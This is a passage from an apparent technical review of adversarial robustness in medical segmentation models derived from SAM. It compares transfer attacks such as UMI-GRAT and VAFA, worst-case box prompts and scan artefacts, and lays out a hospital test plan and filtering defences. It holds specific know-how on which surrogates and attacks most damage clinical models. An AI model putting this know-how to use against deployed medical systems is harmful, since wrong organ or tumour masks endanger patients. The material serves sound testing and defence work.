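| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 74.20 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 65.98 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 94.48 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 121.89 |

Almost all of the gain came from the new loss. MI-FGSM left a Dice score of 37.54 with only the universal start and 6.34 with only the new loss. The 20,000 photographs used for the universal start, the most resource-intensive part of the attack, therefore helped very little on CT. This may be because the start came from SAM's largest encoder, while SAMed uses the smallest. A tester can skip the universal start and still get nearly the full effect.

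The attack is also fast, taking 0.36 seconds per 512 × 512 image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 0.32 seconds for MI-FGSM. A 300-slice scan would take under two minutes.

The evidence has several gaps. Xia and colleagues describe the test data as 3,779 abdominal CT scans, but the Synapse set holds 30 scans, so these are probably slices. The clean Dice and Hausdorff scores exactly match SAMed's published results on twelve test scans, so the attack probably covered the same twelve patients. Xia and colleagues report no run with random noise at the same budget. They also don't state the intensity window, so 10 levels equal 16 HU only if the software used a 400 HU window. Chance is a less likely explanation for the low Dice scores after the attack, because five runs with different random seeds on a subset gave a mean of 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.28.

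SAMed is also very similar to SAM. A model whose encoder changed more during fine-tuning could inherit less of SAM's weakness, and the best evidence on this comes from outside medicine.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* introduced VeSCA in 2025. Most attacks look for a single perturbation, but VeSCA looks for a region of them. It finds four perturbations such that any weighted mixture of the four also damages SAM's embedding, repeats this from four starting points, and draws the final perturbation at random from the resulting region. A perturbation from a large harmful region is more likely to stay harmful if fine-tuning shifts the boundary between harmful and harmless perturbations. VeSCA also replaces the 20,000 photographs with the average features of 40.

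The tests covered shadows, camouflaged animals, road networks in satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which finds objects from text, but no medical targets. The targets included original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders. The road result is the most useful here because the road model appears to be the fully fine-tuned one. VeSCA cut its recall (the share of roads found) from 67.9% to 20.0%, and UMI-GRAT cut it to 23.0%. Retraining all of the encoder's weights therefore did not remove the weakness in that case. The study's headline improvement of 12.7% over earlier attacks is the relative difference between these two reduced recall scores, which are about three percentage points apart.

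The size of the surrogate also matters. On 500 photographs, Xia and colleagues computed attacks on SAM's smallest version and applied them to the largest. UMI-GRAT reduced IoU to 0.154, compared with 0.350 for MI-FGSM. With the middle-sized version as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT transferred slightly worse, reducing IoU on the largest version to 0.287, compared with 0.251 for MI-FGSM. A tester who does not know which version a model is based on should try all three as surrogates.

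### Three-dimensional networks with no link to SAM

Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) report the broadest set of measurements on real scans in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six 3D networks from scratch on each of four datasets. Two were convolutional (U-Net and SegResNet), two used transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR), and two used Mamba, a newer design that processes long sequences efficiently (UMamba-B and UMamba-E). None takes a prompt or starts from SAM's weights.

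The datasets were BTCV (30 abdominal CT scans with 13 organs), AbdomenCT-1k (1,112 abdominal CT scans), ACDC (150 heart MRI scans) and Hecktor (524 combined CT and PET scans of head and neck tumours). The pixel attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the iterative ones, such as PGD, ran for 20 steps.

The team also used VAFA, an attack that some of its members helped introduce in 2023. VAFA cuts the scan into cubes of 32 voxels a side and represents each cube as a sum of waves, from very smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size, much as JPEG compression does, and searches for the step sizes that damage the mask most. For example, a step of 20 changes a wave's strength from 47 to 40, and a step of 30 changes it from 47 to 60. The attack is limited by a maximum step size, which was 30 here.

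The table gives the average Dice points that the six networks lost when the attacker had their weights.

| Attack | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1k | ACDC | Hecktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| FGSM | 21.9 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| PGD | 41.3 | 47.9 | 61.5 | 38.9 |
| VAFA | 56.2 | 58.7 | 33.0 | 26.7 |

In the noise row, random changes within these budgets lower the score by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while adversarial changes lower it by 22 to 62. This suggests that changes of this size do not ruin the scan by themselves.

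VAFA's lead on abdominal CT is harder to interpret because VAFA limits changes to frequency components, not voxels, so some voxels may change by more than 8 levels. On a measure of visual similarity used by Malik and colleagues, VAFA's altered scans were usually closer to the originals than those from the pixel attacks, though not on the heart MRI. The comparison is therefore reasonable in terms of what a human viewer would see, but it does not establish that VAFA is better than PGD at finding attacks under equal limits.

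The Hecktor column probably understates the damage. After PGD, all six networks had a Dice between 33.0 and 34.9, despite their very different designs. The dataset has three classes, background and two kinds of tumour tissue. If the reported Dice averages all three, a score of nearly 100 for background and 0 for both tumour classes gives about 33.3. PGD may therefore have left almost no tumour correctly outlined, in which case the loss of 38.9 points was close to the largest possible. A Dice score for the tumour classes alone would show whether this happened.

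Malik and colleagues conclude that transformer networks are more robust than the others, but that ranking depends on the attack. On BTCV, UNETR lost 24.5 points under PGD and 45.9 under VAFA, so 20 steps of PGD may have missed much of its weakness.

The attacks differed even more when the team computed them on one network (the surrogate) and used them on another. On BTCV, PGD perturbations computed on U-Net lowered the other five networks' scores by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.4 for FGSM and 43.4 for VAFA. Twenty steps of PGD apparently fit the perturbations so closely to the surrogate that they have little effect on other networks. On Hecktor, no attack transferred well. FGSM lowered the other networks' scores by an average of 11.6 to 16.1 points, depending on the surrogate. It was the best attack for every surrogate except SegResNet and UMamba-B, where iterative pixel attacks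 did slightly better.

Rescoring the networks with only some of the frequencies in each perturbation showed that VAFA's effect came mainly from smooth, low-frequency changes. This matters for storage because smooth changes survive resizing and mild filtering better than fine grain does. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, a 2026 study of a U-Net, supports this concern. Cleaning the image first partly undid an attack that added speckle noise but did nothing against one that altered the image's frequencies.

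### SAM-Med3D under transferred attacks

SAM-Med3D, the 3D rebuild of SAM that takes a few clicks per scan, was the only promptable model in the benchmark. The team tested it on scans altered with the perturbations computed on the six networks, rather than attacking it directly. The table gives the range of its Dice scores over these six surrogates.

| Dataset | After FGSM, PGD or CosPGD | After VAFA |
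|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 71.6 to 73.3 | 65.2 to 67.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 75.5 to 77.2 | 68.0 to 71.6 |
| ACDC | 58.9 to 63.6 | 43.3 to 47.0 |
| Hecktor | 34.8 to 38.3 | 36.3 to 40.0 |

(CosPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation.)

Malik and colleagues conclude that SAM-Med3D's score fell less than those of the other networks, and they credit its large training set. The detailed results in their appendix omit its score on clean scans, so readers can't calculate the exact drop. The pixel attacks probably had almost no effect on it, since its scores under them barely vary from one surrogate to the next. If those scores are close to its clean ones, VAFA lowered its score by about 6 to 8 points on BTCV, far less than the 32 to 48 points the other networks lost.

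It is wrong to say that SAM-Med3D "lost little" on the heart MRI. For every surrogate, it scored 13 to 18 points lower under VAFA than under PGD, which would be a large loss for a model that scored only about 60 before the attack. The Hecktor results are weak evidence for or against robustness, because a model with a Dice score under 40 does not outline the tumours well enough for an attack to do much more damage.

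### Why both results can be true

One study suggests that models built on large-scale training inherit weaknesses, while the other suggests that such training makes them more robust. Comparing the surrogates on abdominal CT resolves most of this disagreement.

| Surrogate | Target | What they share | Attack | Dice points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAM | SAMed | Nearly all encoder weights | UMI-GRAT | 77 |
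| Public SAM | SAMed | Nearly all encoder weights | MI-FGSM | 41 |
| U-Net | Five other 3D networks | Training scans | VAFA | 43 |
| U-Net | Five other 3D networks | Training scans | PGD | 1 |
| Six 3D networks | SAM-Med3D | No weights | VAFA | Probably 6 to 8 |
| Six 3D networks | SAM-Med3D | No weights | PGD | Probably under 2 |

Attacks on SAMed succeeded when the attacker had access to SAM, the model it was fine-tuned from, while SAM-Med3D resisted attacks when the attacker had access only to unrelated networks. A model can therefore resist attacks built on unrelated networks but be vulnerable to attacks built on a related one, and SAMed might well have passed the test that SAM-Med3D passed.

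For a hospital, the most relevant test uses attacks built on a model from the same family, because SAM-Med3D's weights are public and an attacker can download the model itself instead of using a U-Net. Large-scale training may still improve robustness, but testing that claim would require a white-box attack on SAM-Med3D and a transfer attack from the public weights to a version that a hospital has fine-tuned.

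### MedSAM, MedSAM2 and Medical SAM3

Searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no attack that perturbs images to fool MedSAM, MedSAM2 or Medical SAM3. The searches did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist. Related work tests MedSAM in other ways. *BREPS* (2026) searches for box prompts that mislead it, and *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 40 kinds of image corruption to it and other medical models.

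The expected effect of an attack on these models depends on how much fine-tuning changed them from their parent models. *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes MedSAM as keeping SAM's encoders and decoder but updating their weights on medical data, which is further evidence that its image encoder changed. Perturbations made on public SAM would therefore probably transfer less well to MedSAM than to SAMed, though the road model suggests that they would still do serious damage. *MedFM-Robust* found that image corruptions reduced the performance of models adapted with LoRA nearly twice as much as that of fully fine-tuned ones. Corruptions such as noise and blur are not attacks, but this ranking is what we would expect if fine-tuned models inherit their parents' weaknesses.

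Medical SAM3 takes the name of the target as text, which probably makes it the easiest of the three to attack. Unlike a box, a phrase doesn't give the model a location to use when the image features are bad. In the AdvPCS study of ordinary images, Zhou and colleagues cut SAM 3's IoU with phrase prompts from 0.875 to below 0.001. In a clinic the attacker can also guess the phrase, since a program that measures livers will nearly always use the prompt "liver".

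An attacker may not even need phrases that match the images. Wang and colleagues shuffled the phrases among their training photographs so that most no longer matched, and the resulting perturbation was weaker but still effective against SAM 3. Training on phrases worked clearly better than training on grids of clicks, so testers of Medical SAM3 should use phrases when searching for a perturbation. Retraining only SAM 3's small output layers recovered little of the lost accuracy, so hospitals that adapt public SAM 3 by retraining its final layers and leaving the image encoder unchanged may remain vulnerable.

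### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to attack medical versions of the model, and both sides have plausible arguments. Scans have low contrast, so even a small perturbation budget is large compared with the differences between tissues. Anatomy is also similar across patients, which should help an attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance. However, public surrogate models were trained on photographs, so their gradients may not predict well how a medical model responds to a scan.

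Xia and colleagues used the same attacks on CT scans and photographs, and their results on SAM's descendants support both arguments to some extent. On photographs of camouflaged animals, MI-FGSM, an ordinary attack, lowered the structure score from 0.883 to 0.372, while the specialised UMI-GRAT lowered it to 0.360. MI-FGSM therefore did about 98% as much damage as UMI-GRAT on these photographs, but only about 54% as much on CT. The scans were harder to attack with ordinary methods, but this protection disappeared once the attacker accounted for the changes in the models' weights.

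Shadow detection doesn't fit a simple split between medical images and photographs. Its images are photographs, but the ordinary attack, MI-FGSM, raised the error rate only from 1.43 to 4.31. UMI-GRAT raised it to 12.46, about four times as large an increase. The results seem to depend on how much the fine-tuned model's task differs from SAM's own, and whether the images are medical is a rough proxy for that difference.

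White-box results do not clearly show whether models are more vulnerable on photographs or on scans. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced SAM's IoU on photographs to 0.235, which corresponds to a Dice of about 0.38. Twenty steps at the same perturbation limit reduced the average Dice of the six 3D networks on BTCV to about 0.36. The models, images and clean scores all differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it does not support the idea that models are far more fragile on scans.

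Effective attacks on photographs and scans may differ more in the type of change they make than in the amount. DarkSAM succeeded on photographs by altering fine texture and leaving smooth shapes alone, while VAFA worked on scans mostly through smooth changes. Malik and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings on photographs, which linked attacks to fine detail. Testing with only attacks designed for photographs could therefore miss the more effective ones, so it is safest to include at least one attack of each type.

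### A test plan for one CT model

SAMed is a good worked example because its scores on clean and attacked scans are public. The tester should first run it on the twelve Synapse test scans and compare the results with the published scores to check that the test works, then run it on scans from at least 30 of the hospital's own patients.

| Run | Change to the scan | Expected mean Dice | What another result would suggest |
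|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 82, with 95 for the liver and 69 for the gallbladder | Wrong window or resizing |
| 2 | None, but saved to DICOM and reloaded | Same as run 1 | The file path alters scans |
| 3 | Random noise, ±10 levels | 80 to 82 | Below 77, the model is sensitive to noise itself |
| 4 | PGD from an unrelated U-Net, 10 levels | 79 to 82 | Surrogate may not be unrelated |
| 5 | MI-FGSM from public SAM, 10 levels | About 41 | Above 60, faulty attack or wrong SAM version |
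| 6 | UMI-GRAT from public SAM, 10 levels | About 5 | Above 20, check the loss and the surrogate's size |
| 7 | Run 6, computed in HU, saved and reloaded | No published figure | – |
| 8 | White-box encoder attack, 100 steps, 10 levels | Below run 6 | Faulty attack |
| 9 | White-box encoder attack, 64 levels | Close to 0 | Faulty attack |

The expected values for runs 3 and 4 are estimates for SAMed based on the 3D networks, which lost at most 1.7 points to noise and about 1 to 2 points to PGD attacks transferred from U-Net on BTCV at a slightly smaller budget. Runs 1, 5 and 6 should come within a few points of the published scores on Synapse. If they do not, the tester should fix the set-up before attacking the hospital's scans.

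Run 7 matters most for a hospital that accepts scans from outside. The perturbation must be stored in the scan file, survive clipping at −125 and 275 HU, and pass through the same software as any other scan. The difference between runs 6 and 7 measures the protection that the hospital's own scan preparation gives by accident. That protection could be large or almost nothing, and a later change to the clipping window could remove it.

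Runs 5 to 8 should be repeated with perturbation budgets of 2, 4 and 8 gray levels, which are about 3, 6 and 13 HU in the abdominal window. A model with a Dice score of 5 at 16 HU but 75 at 3 HU poses a different risk from one that scores 5 at both. For lesions fainter than about 30 HU, only the smaller budgets count, for the reason given above.

The tester should average Dice over the organs and leave out the background, so that an empty mask scores 0 instead of 33. Each result should be a difference within the same patient, which removes most of the variation between patients. That variation is far larger than the effect of a noise control. If Dice has a standard deviation of 10 points between patients, the mean of 30 patients has a standard error of almost 2 points, enough to hide a 1-point loss from noise.

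The whole plan can run on one graphics card. Thirty patients with 150 slices each give 4,500 slices, so run 6 takes 27 minutes at 0.36 seconds per slice. A 100-step white-box attack takes about ten times as long as MI-FGSM with ten steps, or roughly four hours for each budget.

Testing MedSAM2 requires three changes to the plan. The surrogate should be MedSAM2's parent model, the smallest SAM 2.1. The search should use boxes, including some drawn too large. The plan should also include separate runs that attack only the prompted slice. Runs 5 to 8 have no published scores on MedSAM2, so the tester has to rely on the noise control, the 64-level run and a comparison with public SAM 2.1 under the same attack to determine whether the model is robust or the test is broken.

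## Measuring failures that need no attacker: misplaced prompts and poor image quality

People misplace boxes and scanners produce noisy images every day, so ordinary failures probably cause far more wrong masks in clinics than attacks do. Measuring these failures also shows how much of the damage in an attack test comes from the search for the worst case. Suppose a model has a Dice of 0.88 with perfect boxes, 0.81 with boxes that clinicians draw, 0.79 with those boxes plus random noise, and 0.40 with those boxes plus an attack of the same size as the noise. The search then accounts for 0.39 of the total loss of 0.48, and the other 0.09 would occur without an attacker. The 3D networks in the volumetric benchmark lost only about 1 to 2 Dice points to random noise, so misplaced prompts may well cause more of the loss that occurs without an attacker.

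### Boxes drawn by 2,500 people

*BREPS*, published in March 2026, replaced the usual tight boxes, which software fits exactly around the reference mask, with hand-drawn ones. Its 2,500 crowd workers drew 25,000 boxes on 500 images, half of them on mobile devices. Ten datasets supplied 50 images each, and three of the datasets were medical: ACDC (heart MRI), BUID (breast ultrasound) and MedScribble (a mixture of medical images).

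Each worker saw the image for three seconds, then for three more with everything but the target greyed out. The full image then returned without the outline, and the worker drew one box from memory. The workers were not clinicians. Radiologists may make smaller errors in a clinic because they know the anatomy and can zoom and scroll.

*BREPS* tested the boxes on 15 checkpoints (saved versions) of general models and on three medical models. The table shows some of the mean IoU scores, out of 100. The ± figure is the standard deviation of the scores among the 50 people who drew a box on the same image, averaged over images.

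| Model | Heart MRI | Breast ultrasound | Mixed medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest (ViT-B) | 83.4 ± 10.1 | 61.2 ± 9.8 | 48.8 ± 12.8 |
| SAM, middle (ViT-L) | 84.3 ± 9.8 | 63.4 ± 9.1 | 54.2 ± 9.0 |
| RobustSAM, middle (ViT-L) | 43.1 ± 8.3 | 15.4 ± 4.5 | 27.6 ± 7.6 |
| MedSAM | 40.3 ± 8.1 | 63.4 ± 7.8 | 49.2 ± 7.4 |
| SAM-Med2D | 73.9 ± 9.6 | 41.6 ± 11.2 | 39.6 ± 9.4 |

With a tight box, the smallest SAM scored 89.8 on the heart images, about 6 points higher than its average with boxes drawn by real users. The spread between users was larger. Two people who want the same heart chamber outlined could easily get IoUs of 75 and 92.

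RobustSAM (2024) is a version of SAM for degraded photographs. According to *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its developers added four small modules to SAM's mask decoder and trained them on 688,000 artificially corrupted images. On heart MRI, it scored only 45.6 against SAM's 91.3 even with tight boxes, so the boxes were not the main reason for its low score. Training on corrupted photographs may have made the decoder worse at medical images.

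Users can't reliably avoid bad masks by drawing boxes carefully. On most of the datasets, the distance between a user's box and the tight box correlated only weakly with mask quality (0.4 or less on average). Some pairs of boxes that differed by one pixel gave very different masks.

### Searching for the worst box a person might draw

A 1024 × 1024 image has about a trillion possible boxes (1024⁴), too many to try. Even with the centre fixed on the object, varying the width and height takes about a million runs of the model. The team did this for a few images, then switched to a gradient search like those used to attack pixels. The search keeps the image and the model's weights fixed and moves the box's four coordinates for 50 steps, starting from the tight box.

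Without a limit, the search would often push the box off the object altogether. The mask would then be wrong for a trivial reason, and the result would reveal nothing about how the model copes with real users. The team therefore added a realism term based on the distance between a box and the tight box:

d = 1 − IoU of the two boxes + (distance between centres)² / (diagonal of the smallest box enclosing both)² + penalty for a different shape

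They fitted a Gamma distribution p(d), with shape 1.789 and scale 0.121, to the boxes people had drawn. The search then solves

maximise over boxes: Dice loss of the mask + 0.1 × log p(d)

The density p peaks at a distance of about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about an eighth as high, and at 1, the smallest possible distance for a box that misses the object, it is less than 1/250 as high. A box at distance 1 is penalized about 0.56 more than the most typical box, while the Dice loss can rise by at most 1, so the penalty discourages boxes that miss the object but does not rule them out. The density pools boxes from all datasets and devices, including those people drew with a finger on a small screen, so a tester could refit it to clinicians' boxes.

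Reversing the sign of the Dice loss finds the best plausible box instead. Across the 15 general checkpoints and ten datasets, the gap between the best and worst boxes averaged about 30 points of IoU. It was 21 to 28 points for the three sizes of SAM but 38 to 40 for SAM 2.1, so the newer model was more sensitive to the box. For the medical models, the averages over the three medical datasets were:

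| Model | Tight box | Worst box | Best box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 61.5 | 52.4 | 62.4 | 10.0 |
| SAM-Med2D | 64.6 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 49.7 |
| ScribblePrompt | 34.1 | 14.4 | 50.7 | 36.3 |

SAM-Med2D had the highest score with tight boxes but by far the largest gap between its best and worst scores, so a tester who used only tight boxes would have picked the most fragile of the three models. The *BREPS* supplement reports MedSAM's average gap as 14.97, but the best and worst scores it lists give 10.0. The difference comes from one wrong entry for MedScribble.

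The heart MRI results of the search are unreliable. The smallest SAM, with tight boxes, scored 89.8 on the 50 heart images in the user study but 28.5 on all 100 in the search. The choice of images can't explain the gap, because the other 50 would need a negative average score. The team probably processed the images differently in the two experiments. Two other models have heart MRI scores identical to their scores on a set of photographs, which looks like a copying error. The breast ultrasound results are more believable. On those images, the worst box lowered MedSAM's score from 66.9 to 56.6 and SAM-Med2D's from 71.9 to 12.5.

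### Boxes drawn by medical students

People with some training lose much less accuracy. In *Prompting with the human-touch*, Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 medical students to mark bones and implants on 404 CT slices of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip. The students practised first and received written feedback. Their boxes had a median IoU of 0.91 with the tight boxes, whereas the distribution fitted to the crowd workers' boxes implies an average of roughly 0.8.

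The best model for single slices was the smallest SAM 2.1, prompted with a box and a centre click. Its Dice fell from 91.8 with perfect prompts to 89.7 with the students' prompts. The Dice of MedSAM2, the best 3D model, fell from 79.6 to 77.1. These small average drops can hide large individual failures. In one hip scan, the same student drew nearly the same box twice, but the two 3D masks SAM 2.1 produced had a Dice of only 64.1 with each other.

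Faint tumours lack the sharp edges that bones have on CT, so a clinician who outlines tumours may lose more accuracy than these students did. Magg and colleagues give the same caveat. The easiest way for a hospital to find out is to have its own staff draw boxes. The students took about 11 seconds per box, so one clinician could mark 100 slices, with one box each, in about 20 minutes.

### Correcting the box

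A model can also try to repair a poor box before using it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Box Prompt based SAM for Medical Image Segmentation*, built RoBox-SAM to do this in three stages:

1. A small network looks at the image features and the encoded box and predicts how far to move each of the box's four edges. It can repeat the correction up to five times.
2. A second network compares the features before and after the correction and places five clicks, mainly to mark background that the user's box wrongly included.
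3. A third network adds information about edges and texture to the image embedding, which helps the decoder ignore whatever error remains in the box.

The table gives Dice scores on CT for box prompts that the team shifted at random. The baseline is the largest SAM, fine-tuned in the style of MedSAM on the team's own medical images.

| Shift of the box | Baseline | RoBox-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 89.5 |
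| Up to 10% | 77.8 | 88.0 |
| 10–20% | 65.8 | 86.3 |
| 20–30% | 50.0 | 84.2 |

RoBox-SAM was trained on box shifts from the same range used in the test, so the test favours it, and the study included no hand-drawn boxes. RoBox-SAM could also move a box from a faint lesion to a more obvious one nearby, which testers should check on scans with several lesions. It uses image features to correct boxes, so it can't be expected to help when an attacker has damaged those features.

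Training on shifted boxes is simpler but helped the baseline much less, raising its score from 77.8 to 79.5 for shifts of up to 10%.

### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar images

Training on poor boxes can reduce accuracy when the test images also differ from the training images. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM on photographs of skin lesions in six ways, then tested it on skin lesions, breast ultrasound and mammograms. They enlarged the test boxes by up to 200 pixels on a 1024-pixel image. The table shows the change in Dice relative to the original MedSAM for four of the methods, averaged over all box sizes and training settings.

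| What they trained | Skin lesions, same dataset | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | −0.176 |
| LoRA in encoder only | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.052 |
| Encoder and decoder in full | +0.007 | −0.018 |

The method that performed best on familiar images performed worst of the four on unfamiliar ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on scans from one machine and tests it only on those scans could miss a similar drop in performance. SAMed also combines LoRA in the encoder with a retrained decoder, so it is worth testing on other hospitals' scans.

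These averages include boxes larger than any clinician would draw. Enlarging the boxes by 200 pixels made the average mammogram box about 14 times as large, and even the original MedSAM's Dice score on mammograms fell from 0.69 to 0.19. With exact boxes, full fine-tuning on skin lesions improved Dice on unfamiliar images, from 0.82 to 0.90 on ultrasound and from 0.69 to 0.83 on mammograms. Much of the fully fine-tuned model's average loss therefore comes from the enlarged boxes.

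Haralovic and colleagues recommend training with boxes enlarged at random by 0 to 100 pixels, which gave the best results on skin lesions. But on the unfamiliar images, all six methods lost more with this training than with exact boxes. Full fine-tuning lost 0.029 instead of 0.014, and LoRA in both parts lost 0.228 instead of 0.142. The recommendation is sound only for a model that will be used on the same kind of images it was trained on.

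The team also compared each model's internal features with those of the original MedSAM. On unfamiliar images, models whose decoder features had changed less tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.7), while changes in encoder features had little relation to the scores. This suggests adapting the encoder and leaving the decoder unchanged, although the measurements were not independent of one another.

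### Noise, blur and motion

*Robustness of SAM* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied 15 kinds of corruption to 100 photographs at five levels of severity and scored each mask against SAM's mask of the uncorrupted photograph. At the highest severity, the largest SAM kept an IoU of about 0.7 or more under most corruptions, including 0.73 under heavy random noise. The exception was zoom blur, at 0.37. Zoom blur smears an object outwards, so part of that loss may reflect a real shift in the object's outline.

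The same study also tested a computed attack, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, which reduced the IoU to 0.017 with changes far less visible than the heavy noise. The comparison is loose because the corruption scores come from SAM's automatic mode and the attack scores from single clicks, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

Those corruptions mimic the effects of cameras and weather, but medical scans have their own. Patient movement alone spoils a substantial share of clinical MRI scans, according to *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026). The paper gives corruption settings that a tester can copy. Each corruption is applied to a scan rescaled to the range 0 to 1, before the model's own preprocessing. Several alter k-space, the grid of frequency measurements from which an MRI scanner computes the image.

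| Artefact | How to create it | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | Add random noise to the real and imaginary parts of the signal, then take the magnitude | σ = 0.07 | σ = 0.15 |
| Ghosting | Multiply every third line of k-space by α | α = 0.70 | α = 0.45 |
| Spikes | Add two bright points to k-space, of height α times its maximum | α = 0.45 | α = 1.05 |
| Blur | Apply a Gaussian filter of width σ voxels | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1.4 |
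| Uneven brightness | Darken the scan smoothly towards its corners, with strength λ | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.4 |

The other two artefacts change the contrast and remove fine detail. Mielcarz and colleagues chose the severity levels by eye, so these levels don't correspond to clinical grades of image quality. Even the mildest noise has a standard deviation of about 18 brightness levels, roughly twice the usual attack budget, so it can't replace the noise control at the attack's own budget.

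The study tested five 3D image encoders that take no prompts, along with a separate segmentation model. Ghosting and Rician noise damaged the segmentation most. The artefacts that changed the encoders' features most did not always damage the masks most, so a tester should score the masks, not just measure changes in the features.

### RobustMedSAM

RobustMedSAM combines the image and prompt encoders from MedSAM with the mask decoder from RobustSAM. Li and colleagues trained only the decoder, using 35 medical datasets with 12 types of artificial corruption. CT images received Poisson noise and motion artefacts; MRI received Rician noise, Rayleigh noise and motion artefacts; and every type of image received Gaussian noise, blur, and changes in contrast and brightness.

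During training, the model processes a clean and a corrupted copy of each image with the same prompt. The loss compares the mask predicted for the corrupted copy with the reference mask and penalises differences between the decoder's internal features for the two copies.

Given three clicks, RobustMedSAM reached a Dice of 0.719 on corrupted images, compared with 0.613 for SAM. Corruption had lowered SAM's score by only 0.008 on average (from 0.621 to 0.613), so most of the 0.106 difference is not recovered accuracy. On clean images, RobustMedSAM scored 0.620, about the same as SAM. It scored almost 0.1 higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, presumably because the mask part of the loss was computed only on the corrupted copies. A hospital whose scans are mostly clean might therefore gain nothing from it.

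Artificial motion on prostate MRI cut SAM's Dice from 0.639 to 0.453, a serious loss that is not visible in the averages. RobustMedSAM scored 0.779 on the same corrupted scans. With a box prompt, SAM scored 0.836 on motion-damaged MRI.

With box prompts, RobustMedSAM and MedSAM scored almost the same on corrupted images, at 0.804 and 0.801. The scores were this close only because of one microscopy dataset, where RobustMedSAM scored 0.505 and MedSAM 0.244. Over the other five datasets, MedSAM averaged 0.89 and RobustMedSAM 0.85. These results give a hospital that uses box prompts little reason to switch from MedSAM to RobustMedSAM, and even less reason for CT, because none of the six main test datasets contains CT scans. All the corruptions were artificial, and the study did not include a MedSAM trained on corrupted images, so it is unclear whether combining the two models or the extra training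 helped.

### Baseline runs for a hospital's own model

These runs extend the test plan for attacks and should use the same patients.

| Run | Input | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clean scan, tight box | Reference point for every other run |
| B | Clean scan, boxes from at least three clinicians | Mean loss, and the spread between clinicians on each scan |
| C | Clean scan, worst plausible box | Gap from run A, with the realism term fitted to the boxes from run B |
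| D | Noise, blur and motion at several strengths, tight box | Loss for each artefact separately |
| E | Run D with the clinicians' boxes | Whether the two losses add up or compound |
| F | Clean scans from another hospital or scanner | Loss compared with run A |

Run E changes both the box and the image, while most studies change one and hold the other fixed. The clinicians should draw their boxes for this run on the degraded scan, because blur makes the edge harder for them to see too.

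## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

Comparing the attack tests with the baseline runs shows how much accuracy an attacker could remove beyond what poor box prompts and noise already remove. A defence is worthwhile only if it recovers more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean scans. Most teams would first try filtering scans and screening them for tampering, because neither changes the model's weights, and would retrain the model only if these fail.

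A search in late 2026 found no study that defends a medical version of SAM against attacks. Li and colleagues trained RobustMedSAM on degraded scans, not attacked ones. The evidence on defences comes from work on photographs and videos, and on medical networks that take no prompts.

### Filtering the scan

The simplest filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This reduces independent noise of 12 HU per pixel to 4 HU, and it also shrinks a perturbation that varies randomly from pixel to pixel. But if a perturbation raises the whole neighbourhood by 12 HU, the average is still 12 HU too high. The filter also blurs the anatomy. If a lesion is three pixels wide and 20 HU darker than the liver, only its central pixel keeps the full contrast, and the contrast at its corners falls to about 9 HU.

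JPEG compression has a similar weakness. It describes each small block of the image as a sum of waves and rounds off their strengths, which mostly removes fine grain. VAFA, the frequency attack on 3D scans, uses the same kind of rounding, so there is little reason to expect compression to remove it. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2023), which introduced VAFA, cites earlier work on photographs in which frequency attacks did better than pixel attacks against defences meant to remove pixel noise. The thyroid ultrasound study found the same pattern.

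*When Background Matters* (2026) tested two lightweight filters on medical models that answer questions about scans in words. One added random noise to the image, and the other, ComDefend, used a neural network to compress and rebuild it. Under these defences, the study's own attack still had a success score of about 0.51 on one open model and 0.32 on another, compared with 0.42 and 0.21 for an older attack. None of these models outlines organs, but the results suggest that a standard filter may not be enough to protect models that do.

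A more elaborate filter uses wavelets. For a 2 × 2 block of pixels with values a and b above c and d, the Haar wavelet computes four numbers: the smooth part, (a + b + c + d)/2, the diagonal part, (a − b − c + d)/2, and two that describe horizontal and vertical edges. Suppose that uniform tissue has a brightness of 104 and an attacker adds a checkerboard of ±4, giving 100 and 108 above 108 and 100. The whole perturbation is in the diagonal part, so setting that part to zero and reversing the calculation restores 104 everywhere. If the attacker instead brightens all four pixels by 4, the change is in the smooth part and the filter does not remove it.

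Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, built this filter into a U-Net. Their network keeps the smooth part, learns how much of each edge part to keep and drops the diagonal part. It then adds features from the filtered image to features from the original, so the perturbation still reaches the network through the original. Training also adds small random noise to the network's internal features. The filter increases computation by less than 5%.

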